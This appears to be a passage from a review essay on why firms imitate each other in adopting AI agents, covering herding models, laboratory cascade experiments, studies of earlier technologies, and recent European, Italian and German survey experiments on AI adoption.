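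Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers can herd even if able managers' errors are unrelated. In that case a manager wants to be right about the agent, which can conflict with making money for the firm. Suppose an agent initially has a 60% chance of being reliable, and that adopting it gains a firm £100,000 if it is reliable and loses £200,000 if it is not. The owners would want to adopt only if they were at least two-thirds confident that it was reliable. The first manager's pilot goes well, so the manager is 78% confident and adopts. The second manager sees this, but their own pilot goes badly, which brings the chance back to 60%. Adopting would now lose the second firm £20,000 on average, but the manager adopts anyway, because adopting has a 60% chance of looking right and rejecting has only a 40% chance.

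Scharfstein and Stein concluded that managers would not herd unless able managers' errors were correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen trace this conclusion to a special assumption. In a symmetric example like this one, it means that the agent starts out exactly as likely to be reliable as not. A good pilot and a bad pilot then cancel each other out, leaving the second manager indifferent, so the decision depends only on the chance to share the blame.

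Career concerns can even help other firms learn. An owner with little to lose from a bad mail-sorting agent might adopt it whatever the pilot result. A manager who wants to look right would reject it after a bad result, so other firms could infer the result from the manager's decision.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* tests a related model on stock analysts, comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability. The model predicts that people with high reputations herd less, and that people herd more when their information overlaps. The second prediction helps to distinguish reputational herding from learning, since a firm that wants to learn should give less weight to a rival whose evidence duplicates its own. The results broadly support the model. But analysts make frequent forecasts that anyone can check, whereas outsiders may never find out whether a manager's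 refund agent worked.

### The search for legitimacy

Another explanation, from sociology, is that firms want to look like proper, modern organisations. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments or powerful customers, as when a large retailer insists that its suppliers use agents. Mimetic pressure leads firms to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring the same ideas to every employer. The paper links these pressures to uncertain technology and unclear goals, and many firms' plans for AI agents involve both.

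*Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) objects that most research on how innovations spread assumed that they benefit the firms that adopt them. This assumption made it hard to explain how inefficient innovations spread or why firms reject efficient ones. The paper suggests that efficiency and other motives may drive adoption at the same time. With AI agents, some firms might adopt them because they save money, and others because a modern company is supposed to have them.

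Bendor, Huberman and Wu (2018), in *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies*, model choices for which the evidence is weak. Each firm picks the better of two options with probability

αp + (1−α)s

where p is the chance that it would do so alone, s is the share of earlier firms that did so, and α is the weight it gives to its own judgement. If p is 0.7 and one firm starts on each side, the average share choosing the better option begins at 50%. After another thousand firms it is almost exactly 70% if α is 0.9, but only about 59% if α is 0.1. If α is zero, every final split is equally likely, although each history soon settles down and looks as if it could have ended no other way. Bendor and colleagues think that people rely more on their peers when evidence is poor. Their example is the quality circle, a kind of staff discussion group that perhaps 90% of the Fortune 500 had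 adopted by 1985 and most had dropped by 1987.

A firm that wants legitimacy copies what is common, whether or not it works, while other firms copy only those that are doing better than they are. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) compares these rules in a simulation of 1,000 firms. Copying successful firms produced a rapid takeoff in nearly every run, while copying the majority typically left adoption at about 1%. The model's assumptions strongly favour copying successful firms, because adopters grow ten times as fast as other firms on average and only 1% of firms start as adopters. Still, it is hard to see how a wish to fit in could start a trend, so legitimacy is more plausible as a reason for late adopters to join.

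### Why adoption figures cannot separate them

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the general difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who knew nothing of optics and saw a person and their mirror image move together could not tell which caused the other to move. Manski (2006) adds in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that both might be responding to something else. Similarly, a firm may adopt because its industry has, but the industry's adoption rate is made up of its firms' decisions, and a common shock may have led them all to adopt.

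The linear model in Manski's working paper, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), shows how two explanations can fit the same figures. Suppose a firm's chance of adopting is β times its industry's adoption rate, plus an amount c for its own circumstances, such as how much routine paperwork it has. Averaging over the industry gives

adoption rate = c / (1−β)

If 40% of retailers and 20% of mining companies use agents, the strength of imitation, β, may be zero, with circumstances alone producing both rates. But β may equally be 0.5, with circumstances contributing only 20% and 10% and imitation doubling both. If firms could not see each other, adoption would stay the same in the first case and fall by half in the second.

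A simple regression can't distinguish imitation from other reasons firms adopt together. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, points out that regressing individual behaviour on the group's average always gives a coefficient of exactly one, whatever the group or cause. Researchers can make progress if they can identify which peers each firm watches and measure the firm's circumstances well, but they can rarely do either. Timing helps only if they also know how long firms take to respond. If a bank deploys an agent in March and its smaller competitors deploy one in June, the competitors may have copied the bank, or they may have taken longer to approve a model that came out in February.

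Proof that firms influence each other's adoption would not show why they imitate. Manski distinguishes between people who imitate because they think others know more and people who simply prefer to act like others. New information can change or end the first kind of imitation but should not affect the second. Publishing an agent's failure rate might therefore stop a cascade but do little to deter firms that want to look modern.

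### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ more clearly in how a firm should behave in particular circumstances.

| Explanation | What the firm responds to | After its own bad pilot | If competition is stronger | After bad public news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational cascade | Peers' adoption, and their results if visible | Adopts, believing the agent is probably reliable | Little change, unless rivals' adoption cuts its gain | May quickly return to its own evidence |
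| Payoff complementarity | Adoption by rivals or by users of the same system, even with poor results | Adopts despite its doubts | Copies more if holding out loses customers, less if late adopters gain little | Continues while rivals keep their edge |
| Reputational herding | Adoption by firms whose managers are compared with its own | Adopts, and its managers hide their doubts | Depends on how owners judge managers | Leaves when others do |
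| Legitimacy | How common adoption is among respected firms, whatever their results | Adopts in name but may use the agent little | Copies less, since poor performance costs more | Continues until respected firms stop |
| Common cause, such as a better model | The agent's quality and price, not peers' adoption | Rejects or restricts the agent | Adopts sooner if the agent cuts costs | Reconsiders if the news applies to its own use |

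These are tendencies, and one firm may have several motives. A firm's response to a bad pilot distinguishes the last explanation from the other four, because it is the only one in which the firm acts on the result. To tell the other four apart, researchers need to know what the firm believes. Manski found that survey respondents give coherent and useful answers when researchers ask for probabilities, although economists have long distrusted what people say about their own beliefs.

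### Measuring the evidence first

In an ideal test, several hundred firms would run the same pilot of the same agent. Researchers would record each firm's result, its estimate of the chance that the agent is reliable, and the permissions it intended to grant, all before the firms learned anything about each other. They would then tell a random half of the firms that two similar firms had adopted the agent after their own pilots, and ask every firm again for its estimate and intended permissions. Both halves would face the same new models and price cuts, so any difference between them would come from the news about peers.

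The firms with bad pilots would be the most informative. If they reason as in the basic model, the news should raise their confidence from 30% to 70%, and they should adopt. If they care only about losing customers, they should adopt even though their confidence stays at 30%. Researchers could also arrange for some managers' boards to see the pilot results. Those managers could no longer seem competent by hiding a bad result, so reputational herding should weaken. Keeping some firms' decisions secret from outsiders would similarly weaken those firms' motive to adopt for legitimacy.

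Laboratory experiments come closest to this design on private signals, and the European Central Bank's survey comes closest on news about real peers. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) is the closest match on motives. It reports an experiment in which a Brazilian brokerage offered a new investment to 150 pairs of friends or relatives, with a minimum stake of about half the median investor's monthly income. If the first investor in a pair chose to buy, a lottery decided whether the purchase went through. Among the second investors, 42% bought when they heard nothing about the first, 71% when they heard that the first had wanted to buy but lost the lottery, and 93% when they heard that the first had bought.

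The first increase, of 29 percentage points, shows the effect of learning from someone else's choice. The further increase of 22 points shows the effect of that person owning the investment, perhaps because friends want to follow it together or keep up with each other. But Bursztyn and colleagues asked about beliefs only afterwards, and investing your own savings alongside a friend is very different from buying software for a company.

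They suggest using the same design to study technology adoption. A vendor with too few places for a new agent could allocate them by lottery and tell other shops which rivals had applied and which had won. A shop whose rival had applied and lost would learn that the rival thought well of the agent, but the rival would not yet be able to offer faster refunds.

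## Evidence from laboratories and earlier technologies

In a laboratory, researchers can give people private signals and see whether they use them, which is rarely possible with firms. These experiments show that cascades happen, but less often than the theory predicts. Studies of earlier technologies and of stock analysts show people following each other when more is at stake, but leave more doubt about why they do it.

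### Guessing the urn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, and the other with one light and two dark. The experimenters picked an urn at random without showing which. Six people then took turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and guess the urn. Everyone heard the guesses. A correct guess earned $2. Since a single ball points to the right urn two-thirds of the time, this is the basic model with p = 2/3.

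Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. The design rules out several other explanations. Participants earned money only for being right, so they gained nothing by matching each other, and they had no customers or careers at stake. The guesses were their only common source of news. Some people therefore set aside their own evidence because they think others know more.

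It is less clear that participants reason as the theory supposes. If all six people reasoned perfectly, about 82% of their guesses would still match their own ball, because most people either choose before a cascade starts or draw a ball that agrees with it. Only the other 18% would differ from the guesses of someone who ignores the crowd. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested whether cascades happen for the reasons the theory gives, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than perfect reasoning did.

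*Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) describes a way to tell whether someone who agrees with the crowd is in a cascade. Participants received signals of varying strength and stated, before seeing theirs, how strong it would have to be for them to choose each option. Someone who follows the crowd is in a cascade if no signal would change their mind, and only part of a herd if some signal would. A researcher could similarly ask a firm, before its pilot, how many failed refunds would stop it from deploying the agent.

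### Too much faith in one's own signal

Weizsäcker (2010) combined the data from 13 cascade experiments and estimated, for each situation, whether a participant would have earned more by going against their own signal. When going against it would have earned them more, participants did so only 44% of the time. Most stuck with their own signal until there was about a 68% chance that it was wrong.

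Part of this stubbornness came from how Weizsäcker measured it, as Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) show in a comment on the paper, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that participants happened to get, although the experimenters had fixed the true accuracy in advance. With few draws, luck distorts such estimates. In four of the experimental treatments, even the first participant, who had only a private signal to go on, seemed to do better by ignoring it. To check the method, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players with correct expectations who made occasional random mistakes. When going against their signals was the right choice, these players did so 88% of the time, but Weizsäcker's method gave 61%.

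They then used the true accuracy to analyse 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, mostly from the same experiments. People went against their own signal in 60% of the cases where this paid, and followed it in 92% of the cases where that paid. The point at which half of them abandoned their own signal fell from 68% to 61%. Their mistakes lost them fairly little money, as they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned in the first kind of case and 93% in the second. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found almost no bias towards people's own signals. Its participants faced many such situations and may have learned from practice, which firms rarely get with a decision as large as deploying an agent.

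Cascades among real firms may therefore start later than in the basic model, and some that the theory predicts may not form at all. This can help the group. Suppose every shop gives its own pilot twice the weight of anyone else's, and the other shops know this. With a precision of 0.7, a shop with a bad pilot will follow the others only when adoptions outnumber rejections by three, not two. On average, about 6.4 shops use their own pilots before a cascade starts, up from 3.4, and the chance that the cascade is correct rises from 84.5% to 92.7%. But the extra weight can hurt the individual shop. One that sees two adoptions and rejects the agent because of its own bad pilot will be wrong 70% of the time.

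### When a signal costs money

People may also collect more evidence than the theory predicts. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, let participants buy a signal for a small fee. If everyone reasoned perfectly, the first person would buy a signal and all the others would copy that person's choice without buying one, like the shops in the earlier example with a £15,000 pilot. Participants instead bought more signals than was worthwhile. They bought fewer once a run of identical choices had begun, but still too many.

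Kübler and Weizsäcker explain this by limits in how people reason about each other's reasoning. A participant may be able to work out what the first person's choice reveals, but has more trouble working out what the second person inferred from it, and even more trouble with the third person's inferences. Participants also seem to have overestimated how often earlier people made mistakes, which made a signal of their own look more valuable.

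The experiment shows that people do not always stop gathering evidence when copying is cheaper. It is weaker evidence about how much firms will test AI agents, because a participant could buy a signal of known quality at once, while a shop has to collect old complaints, work out the correct refund for each, and pay someone to check the agent's answers. A firm might therefore want more evidence, as the participants did, and still not get it.

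### Longer runs are harder to break

According to the basic theory, a firm with much better evidence than its predecessors should be able to break a cascade. *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) tested this by letting better-informed participants guess after watching a sequence of guesses by less-informed ones. The better-informed participants had signals strong enough to outweigh any cascade, so they should always have followed those signals. But when their signals contradicted the cascade, they broke it only about a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses.

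Participants also reported how confident they were. Their confidence kept rising with the number of identical guesses, although guesses made within a cascade contain no new evidence. So people seem to give too little weight to the first few choices they see and too much to a long run. Limited reasoning could cause both mistakes. Someone who doubts that earlier people chose well will discount two identical choices. But the same person can find seven overwhelming, even if the last five people were copying, because of correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related choices as independent evidence.

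If managers think the same way, a herd that settles on the wrong choice may be slow to form but hard to stop. The better-informed participants' only reason to join the crowd was their beliefs, while managers often have other reasons as well.

The experimenters never swapped the urn during a round, but an AI agent that two shops adopted in spring may run on a different model by autumn. Suppose a third shop thinks the agent may have changed so much that the earlier adoptions are no longer useful evidence, in which case it would see even odds that the agent is worth adopting. With pilots of precision 0.7, the shop's own pilot affects its decision again once it puts the chance of such a change above 42%. Frequent changes to agents should therefore make rational cascades shorter than they are with urns, provided that firms notice the changes and allow for them. Cascades would not shorten in this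 way among people who go on counting old choices as fresh evidence.

### Choosing software

Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009), in *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet*, looked for cascades in downloads from a large software website that ranked the programs in each category by popularity and published users' reviews. Downloads jumped or dropped when a program's rank changed. This would not be expected if people chose programs only by quality, because a program could move up one place by having slightly more downloads than its neighbour. Good reviews increased downloads of less popular programs but made no difference to the most popular one, as if people stopped looking for further evidence once they saw which program was in first place.

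The pattern persisted after the researchers allowed for network effects, word of mouth and the normal growth of a new product, so none of those is likely to be the whole explanation. Convenience is harder to rule out, because people see the top of a list first and may not read further. Duan and colleagues also couldn't see what each user privately knew about a program, so they tested a consequence of cascades rather than whether people set aside their own evidence.

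Downloading a program is more like piloting an agent than deploying one, since a user can delete the program a minute later. If an online marketplace ranked agents by number of customers, firms might well use the ranking to choose which agents to try first. Even if every firm then tested carefully, a better agent far down the list might never get a pilot. A ranking by total customers would also favour agents that were good last year, unless the marketplace counted only recent use.

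There is less evidence on how managers choose expensive business systems. *Informational Cascades in IT Adoption* argues from theory and examples, without data on managers' decisions, so it cannot rule out any of the explanations. It does point out that managers, unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, can ask earlier adopters how a system performed. This should make wrong cascades rarer and easier to reverse. But a competitor may have no reason to answer honestly, and the returns on business software are hard to measure. When a technology is new, few people other than its vendors have much experience of it.

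According to the article, switching to another system can also cost more than the system itself, once retraining staff and rebuilding connected software are included. A firm that regrets its choice may therefore keep the system for years, and outsiders may mistake this for satisfaction. Faults should show up faster in AI agents than in many older systems, because a busy refund agent makes enough decisions in a month to show a failure rate of one in a hundred. But these agents may be just as hard to remove if a firm has already let go of the staff who handled refunds.

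### Shops that went online

Opening an online shop was a bigger commitment than downloading a program, and retailers could watch each other do it for years. Researchers followed 387 publicly listed US retailers with physical stores from 1995 to 2018 to see which began selling online. They distinguished the influence of peers' decisions to go online from that of peers' results afterwards.

From 1995 to 2001, retailers responded to both their peers' decisions and the results of those decisions. From 2002, they responded only to the results. Among their peers, retailers followed the decisions of top performers and of retailers similar to themselves, but only the top performers' results affected them.

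To show that retailers influenced each other, the researchers had to address the reflection problem that Manski described. They did this using retailers' peer groups, which overlap only in part. Suppose a bookseller watches a toy chain, and the toy chain also watches a clothing chain that the bookseller ignores. If the clothing chain's move online leads the toy chain to follow, and the bookseller then goes online too, the toy chain's decision is a better explanation for the bookseller's move than some circumstance peculiar to booksellers and toy chains. The method depends on the clothing chain's move being connected to the bookseller's only through the toy chain. If faster home internet persuaded all three to go online, the researchers could mistake its effect for influence.

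If the method worked, the findings rule out a common shock as the whole explanation. They also count against the idea that retailers only wanted to look modern, because a retailer with that motive would have cared much less about results. They don't fit a cascade based on decisions alone, at least after 2001, since retailers were still responding to new evidence. Competition is harder to exclude, because a leading chain that succeeds online shows other retailers that online selling can work but may also take their customers.

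Firms might similarly copy each other's use of AI agents at first and pay more attention to results later. But retailers had years to see results, and investors could read a listed company's sales in its accounts. Few companies publish how often their refund agents make mistakes, and last year's result may concern a model that the vendor has since replaced. If firms learn only from top performers' results, as the retailers did, they will also miss agents' failures at weaker firms. A leading retailer may succeed with an agent because its order records are unusually tidy.

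### Analysts who followed and then left

Few studies of herding check whether followers later regretted their choice. *Fool's Gold* (Rao, Greve and Davis, 2001) did so for securities analysts, who forecast companies' profits for Wall Street investment firms, by studying their coverage of companies listed on the NASDAQ National Market. Analysts have time to cover only a limited number of companies and must choose them before knowing much about them. An analyst who is unsure about a company can check whether several others have recently begun to cover it, since they may have found something promising. Rao and colleagues call this social proof, or using other people's actions to judge the value of doing the same.

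Rao and colleagues found that analysts were more likely to begin covering a company when their peers had recently done so. Analysts who joined after such a run tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were more likely than other analysts to stop covering it later. The researchers interpret these findings as a cycle in which people imitate, are disappointed, and leave.

Some of the departures would happen even if every follower reasoned perfectly. In the basic model with a precision of 0.7, a third shop that adopts an agent despite its own bad pilot has a 30% chance of finding the agent unreliable, compared with 7% if its pilot was good. Followers with contrary evidence should therefore give up more often, but they should not be overoptimistic on average, because a shop in this position that is 70% confident will be right 70% of the time. The analysts' excessive forecasts suggest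 that they read more into their peers' choices than was justified, much like the laboratory participants whose confidence kept growing during a cascade.

Analysts had other reasons to be optimistic. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001), they often feared losing their contacts among a company's managers if they advised clients to sell its shares. But that pressure applied to all analysts, so it doesn't readily explain why followers were more optimistic than others. A common cause is a more serious alternative explanation. A company with a year of exceptional growth will attract many analysts at once, and those who arrive last may base their forecasts on profits that are about to return to normal. They would be disappointed and stop covering the company even if they had never looked at what other analysts did. A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing companies of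 similar size and growth, but analysts may have seen signs of promise that the data don't include.

The departures count against conformity as an explanation. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a preference for conformity, or pressure to conform, would tend to make practices stable, whereas behaviour based on a cascade can easily change. If analysts had covered companies only to be like their peers, disappointing profits would have given them little reason to stop while the others continued. The study is weaker evidence against reputational herding. Employers and clients can compare analysts' forecasts, so covering a popular company may have protected an analyst's career, and so may dropping it once its profits fell short.

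Analysts often dropped a disappointing company without announcing it. This is another case of one-sided observation, and it would help explain how others could keep following after the first disappointments.

If firms adopt agents as these analysts chose companies, those that deploy soon after their peers are likely to overestimate their savings, and to withdraw their agents more often than firms that relied on their own tests. Improvements in AI would make this pattern harder to detect. A shop might deploy a refund agent a year too early, put up with its errors for six months, and then receive a better model from the vendor before anyone decides to remove it. The decision would look sound to an outsider, even though the errors had harmed customers. Another shop might drop its agent because a rival vendor sells a better one, which wouldn't mean it regretted using agents. To test for the cycle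 that Rao and colleagues describe, researchers would need to record what each firm expected when it deployed its agent, and whether it later stopped using agents for the work, cut their permissions or switched to a newer agent.

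## Evidence from firms adopting AI

The studies of online shops and stock analysts had to infer influence from who acted after whom. In three recent experiments on AI adoption, researchers instead told randomly chosen firms how many of their peers had adopted AI. Choosing the firms at random avoids the reflection problem, but it doesn't establish why the firms responded.

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, added questions to a European Central Bank survey in late 2025. Executives at 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries guessed what share of similar firms, in the same sector and size class, had invested in AI by June 2025. They made one guess for their own country and one for Germany, France and Italy together. The researchers then told a random half of the executives the actual shares, which they had calculated from an earlier round of the survey. Afterward,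 all the executives forecast how many of these similar firms would invest in AI over the next year, and said what percentage of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

Earlier that year, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. They asked about AI and robots together, and told half the firms what share of their competitors used either. The firms then said whether they planned to use predictive AI, generative AI or robots by 2027.

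*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) followed firms in Germany for a year to see which of them adopted AI. The registered plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), had three groups of around 2,000 firms. One would be told nothing, another about studies in which generative AI had raised productivity substantially, and the third how many firms in its industry had been using AI a year earlier.

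### Firms guess low

On average, firms in the European experiment estimated that about 16% of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI. Baumann and colleagues report that firms underestimated this share by an average of 14 percentage points, and the share among similar firms in Germany, France and Italy by an average of 7 points.

Other publications on the same survey give different figures. The summary of the European Central Bank's edition of the paper, *Innovation without borders?*, puts the gap at more than 20 points, although the main text repeats the 14 and 7. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports that 80% of firms underestimated their domestic peers, by 18 points on average. The gap was 14 points for small and medium-sized firms, 25 for large ones, and about 5 for firms in information technology and research.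 If this paper gave large firms more weight, that could explain part of the difference.

Italian firms made larger errors. Cullen and colleagues found that 93% of them underestimated their competitors' use of AI or robots by at least 2.5 points, and that the average gap was 24.6 points.

All these gaps depend on how well the researchers measured the truth. For the European experiment, they divided the earlier survey's respondents into 96 groups by country, sector and size. The average group had 56 firms and the smallest had three. With 56 firms and a true share of 28%, sampling error alone could easily make the estimate 12 points too high or too low. Ferrando and colleagues report that 89% of larger trading firms in Belgium had invested in AI, compared with 19% in the Netherlands. But such errors go in both directions, so they can't explain why firms guessed low in all twelve countries.

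Differing definitions might explain some of this gap. The earlier survey described AI broadly, as technology that streamlines processes and production, and gave data analysis and process automation among its examples. A firm might count its own automated invoicing as AI but overlook its rivals' invoicing when guessing how many had invested. Cullen and colleagues cite an EU statistical survey in which only 13.5% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, and a guess of 16% is not low by that measure. Their own benchmark counted firms that planned to adopt AI or robots by the end of 2024 as adopters, so any plans that fell through would make the guesses look less accurate than they were.

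Firms do seem to judge themselves by a looser standard than their rivals. Italian firms that had not heard the true figure expected 19% of their competitors to use AI or robots by 2027, yet about half of them planned to use AI themselves. In the European experiment, 78% of the uninformed firms planned to invest something in AI, but on average they expected only 24% of their domestic peers to do so. (Ferrando and colleagues report that just 22% of small and medium-sized firms had such plans. But they also report that these firms planned to devote close to 10% of their investment to AI on average, so the 22% would have to devote about 45% of theirs. The higher figure seems more plausible.)

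Whatever the true rate was, a guess that one in six similar firms has invested in AI fits poorly with the idea that managers saw their peers rushing into it. Across countries, the share of firms that had invested was also almost unrelated to the share their peers guessed. Actual rates ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, while average guesses ranged only from about 12% to 22%. The leading countries are therefore unlikely to have moved ahead because firms believed their domestic rivals were rushing into AI.

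Some British adopters interviewed in 2025 had the opposite impression, that most businesses already used AI. But they had adopted AI themselves and were talking about businesses in general, whereas the European survey asked about firms of the same size and sector. A shopkeeper could easily believe both that most businesses use AI and that few similar shops do.

Low guesses don't rule out cascades, either. In the basic model, two early adopters are enough to start one, and a firm can follow a few prominent companies without knowing the overall rate. Firms in every country in the European experiment believed that their peers in Germany, France and Italy invested more than those at home. The average rate was actually slightly lower in those three countries (25%) than in the other nine (29%).

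### What the true figures change

In both surveys, firms that heard the true figures raised their forecasts of what their rivals would do and changed some of their own plans.

| Firms' answers | Without the true figures | With the true figures |
|---|---|---|
| **European experiment** | | |
| Share of domestic peers that will invest in AI within a year | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Share of peers in Germany, France and Italy that will do so | 28.2% | 31.5% |
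| Share of the firm's own investment that will go to AI | 8.3% | 10.1% |
| **Italian experiment** | | |
| Share of competitors that will use AI or robots by 2027 | 19.3% | 27.4% |
| Firms planning to use robots by 2027 | 37.6% | 44.3% |
| Firms planning to use predictive AI by 2027 | 48.1% | 50.2% |
| Firms planning to use generative AI by 2027 | 52.2% | 52.0% |

The European firms that heard the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, over a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by the others (p < 0.001). The effect came mostly from firms that had guessed far too low. Before any firm heard the figures, both halves of the sample were about equally likely to use AI.

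Baumann and colleagues separated the influence of domestic and foreign peers by using differences in the mistakes firms had made about each group. Suppose two firms both guess that 20% of their domestic peers have invested in AI when the true figure is 40%, and both are right about foreign peers. Only one of them is then told the true figures. If that firm now expects 8 percentage points more of its domestic peers to invest than the other firm does, and plans to put 4 percentage points more of its own investment into AI, then each extra point in the share of domestic peers it expects to invest has raised its own planned AI share by half a point.

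Combining such comparisons across all the firms gives an estimated increase of 0.57 points in a firm's own planned investment for each extra point it expects from domestic peers. The estimate for foreign peers is −0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The news raised expected investment by 4.3 points for domestic peers and 3.3 points for foreign peers, so the two estimates together imply that firms' own plans would rise by about 1.7 points (4.3 × 0.57 − 3.3 × 0.22), close to the observed rise of 1.8 points.

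The foreign estimate measures the effect of expecting more investment abroad but no change at home. In practice, firms partly based their forecasts for domestic rivals on their beliefs about foreign ones, so foreign news could still affect their plans indirectly. The comparison is also less clear for German, French and Italian firms, because the interviewers worded the question so that the "foreign" figure included peers in the firm's own country.

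The 0.57 slope does not show how much AI investment is due to imitation. Firms without the news expected about 24% of their domestic peers to invest. If the same slope held down to zero, expecting no domestic peers to invest would cut these firms' own planned share by about 13 points. That share was only 8.3%, so the slope must be flatter somewhere. The method also gives most weight to firms that began with the largest errors and revised their expectations the most, and other firms may respond less.

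The news had a clearer effect on how much firms planned to invest than on whether they would invest at all. The estimated effect on whether they would invest was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This makes the Italian results less puzzling, since Cullen and colleagues measured whether firms planned to use each technology, not how much they would spend on it. They found a clear effect for robots but not for AI, though their AI estimates were imprecise enough to be consistent with an increase of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI or 5.1 points for generative AI.

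The figure the Italian firms received was also ambiguous, because a clothing manufacturer that learns that 40% of its competitors use AI or robots doesn't know which they use. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms responded more on robots than on AI because robots are an established technology that many competitors use extensively, while most of those using AI were still experimenting. A firm might reasonably feel less urgency to follow a rival that is only experimenting. More firms also already planned to use AI than robots, which left less room for an increase.

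The result for robots has its own weaknesses. If the news changed nothing, at least one of three independent tests would still show an effect this strong about 8% of the time. The team registered the trial (Cullen 2025, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*) after analysing the firms' first answers, so the registration can't show what they had originally planned to test. The European team registered its design in advance, as *Innovation Across Borders*. Most of the Italian firms could also edit their guesses after seeing the true figure, and some appear to have done so, so the researchers had to estimate the original guesses from the firms' other characteristics. However, the effect was 11.2 points among firms that had probably underestimated their competitors the most and 3.4 points among the rest, as one would expect if the news was responsible, although this difference could be due to chance.

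### Learning from rivals or keeping up with them

A firm might increase its AI budget because its rivals' investment gives it a better opinion of AI, or because it fears losing customers to them. Only the first is social learning, which an informational cascade requires. Baumann and colleagues recognise that comparing domestic and foreign peers doesn't separate the two motives. Domestic rivals are usually closer competitors, but they are also a better guide to what would work in the firm's own market.

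They therefore checked whether firms responded more where domestic competition was likely to be stronger. The table shows how much each extra point of expected domestic investment added to different firms' plans.

| How the researchers divided firms | Stronger domestic competition | Weaker domestic competition |
|---|---|---|
| By turnover | 0.84* (smaller firms) | 0.43 (larger firms) |
| By market concentration | 0.80* (less concentrated) | 0.42 (more concentrated) |
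| By how easily the sector's products cross borders | 0.68 (less easily) | 0.47* (more easily) |
| By share of sales exported | 0.71* (lower) | 0.49 (higher) |

\* Less reliable, because the news had a weaker effect on these firms' expectations.

All four comparisons point towards competition, but each uses one of the less reliable estimates. Each estimate is in effect the change in a group's plans divided by the change in its expectations. If expectations barely changed, a small error in either measurement can greatly alter the result.

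Learning from other firms could also produce this pattern. Small firms can run fewer tests of their own, so they have more to learn from others. A firm that sells only in its home country may learn more from domestic peers than an exporter does, because those peers serve the same kind of customer.

In Italy, the pattern for market concentration was the reverse. The news had a somewhat larger effect on plans for robots in more concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, where competition should be weaker, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part, since even firms with apparently little competition responded. That is plausible, but concentration is an imperfect measure of competitive pressure, because a firm with one large rival may watch its competition more anxiously than a firm with many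 small ones.

A more direct approach is to ask firms what they think of AI before and after the news. Menkhoff found that German firms' beliefs about AI's potential to raise productivity increased after the two kinds of news, as they should if firms learn from the news. The firms' uncertainty did not fall, but learning doesn't always reduce uncertainty. For example, a shop might raise its estimate of the chance that a refund agent is reliable from 30% to 50%. It then thinks better of the agent but is less certain whether the agent is reliable.

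News about competitors also affected firms' behaviour. Firms already using AI cut their prices, which suggests competition, since they had just learned that their lead over rivals was smaller than they thought. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. Some of them probably concluded that AI would help them too, since worry about rivals alone should have made them more pessimistic. The German evidence therefore partly supports both explanations, but it doesn't show how much each contributes to a decision to adopt.

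### From plans to adoption

The European and Italian experiments measured firms' stated plans, which executives don't have to carry out. An executive who has just heard that half of similar firms have invested in AI may name a higher figure to avoid seeming backward, or because a large number is fresh in their mind. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because European firms responded to the domestic figure but not detectably to the foreign one, and Italian firms changed their plans for robots but not for AI. Embarrassment should have affected all of these answers. But even a sincere plan may be dropped when the firm sets its budget.

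Of the three experiments, only the German one has evidence on what firms actually did. The news made AI adoption more likely a year later in firms where the person answering the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This is plausible because news would do little if it reached someone who couldn't act on it. However, an effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect in the whole sample, since researchers can divide a sample in many ways. The public part of Menkhoff's registration doesn't mention this division.

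It is also unclear how much of the later adoption was due to news about peers. Menkhoff links this adoption to the change in firms' beliefs about productivity, and about half of the informed firms were meant to hear about productivity studies instead of their industry's adoption rate. A firm that adopts AI after reading about such a study is responding to public evidence about the technology rather than following its competitors.

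The Italian team planned to survey its firms again after about twelve months and link their answers to administrative records. Tax and customs data could show, for instance, whether firms that heard about their competitors later bought more from companies that sell robots.

Even evidence that firms had adopted AI would not show whether doing so was wise. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that firms invest too little in AI because they underestimate their competitors' adoption, which is why some of these researchers favour publicizing adoption rates. If they are right, firms' beliefs about each other were holding AI investment down in late 2025. But calling this underinvestment assumes that the extra spending would pay off, which the experiments didn't test. News of other firms' investment could also lead a firm to spend more on something that doesn't work.

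### Clusters of users

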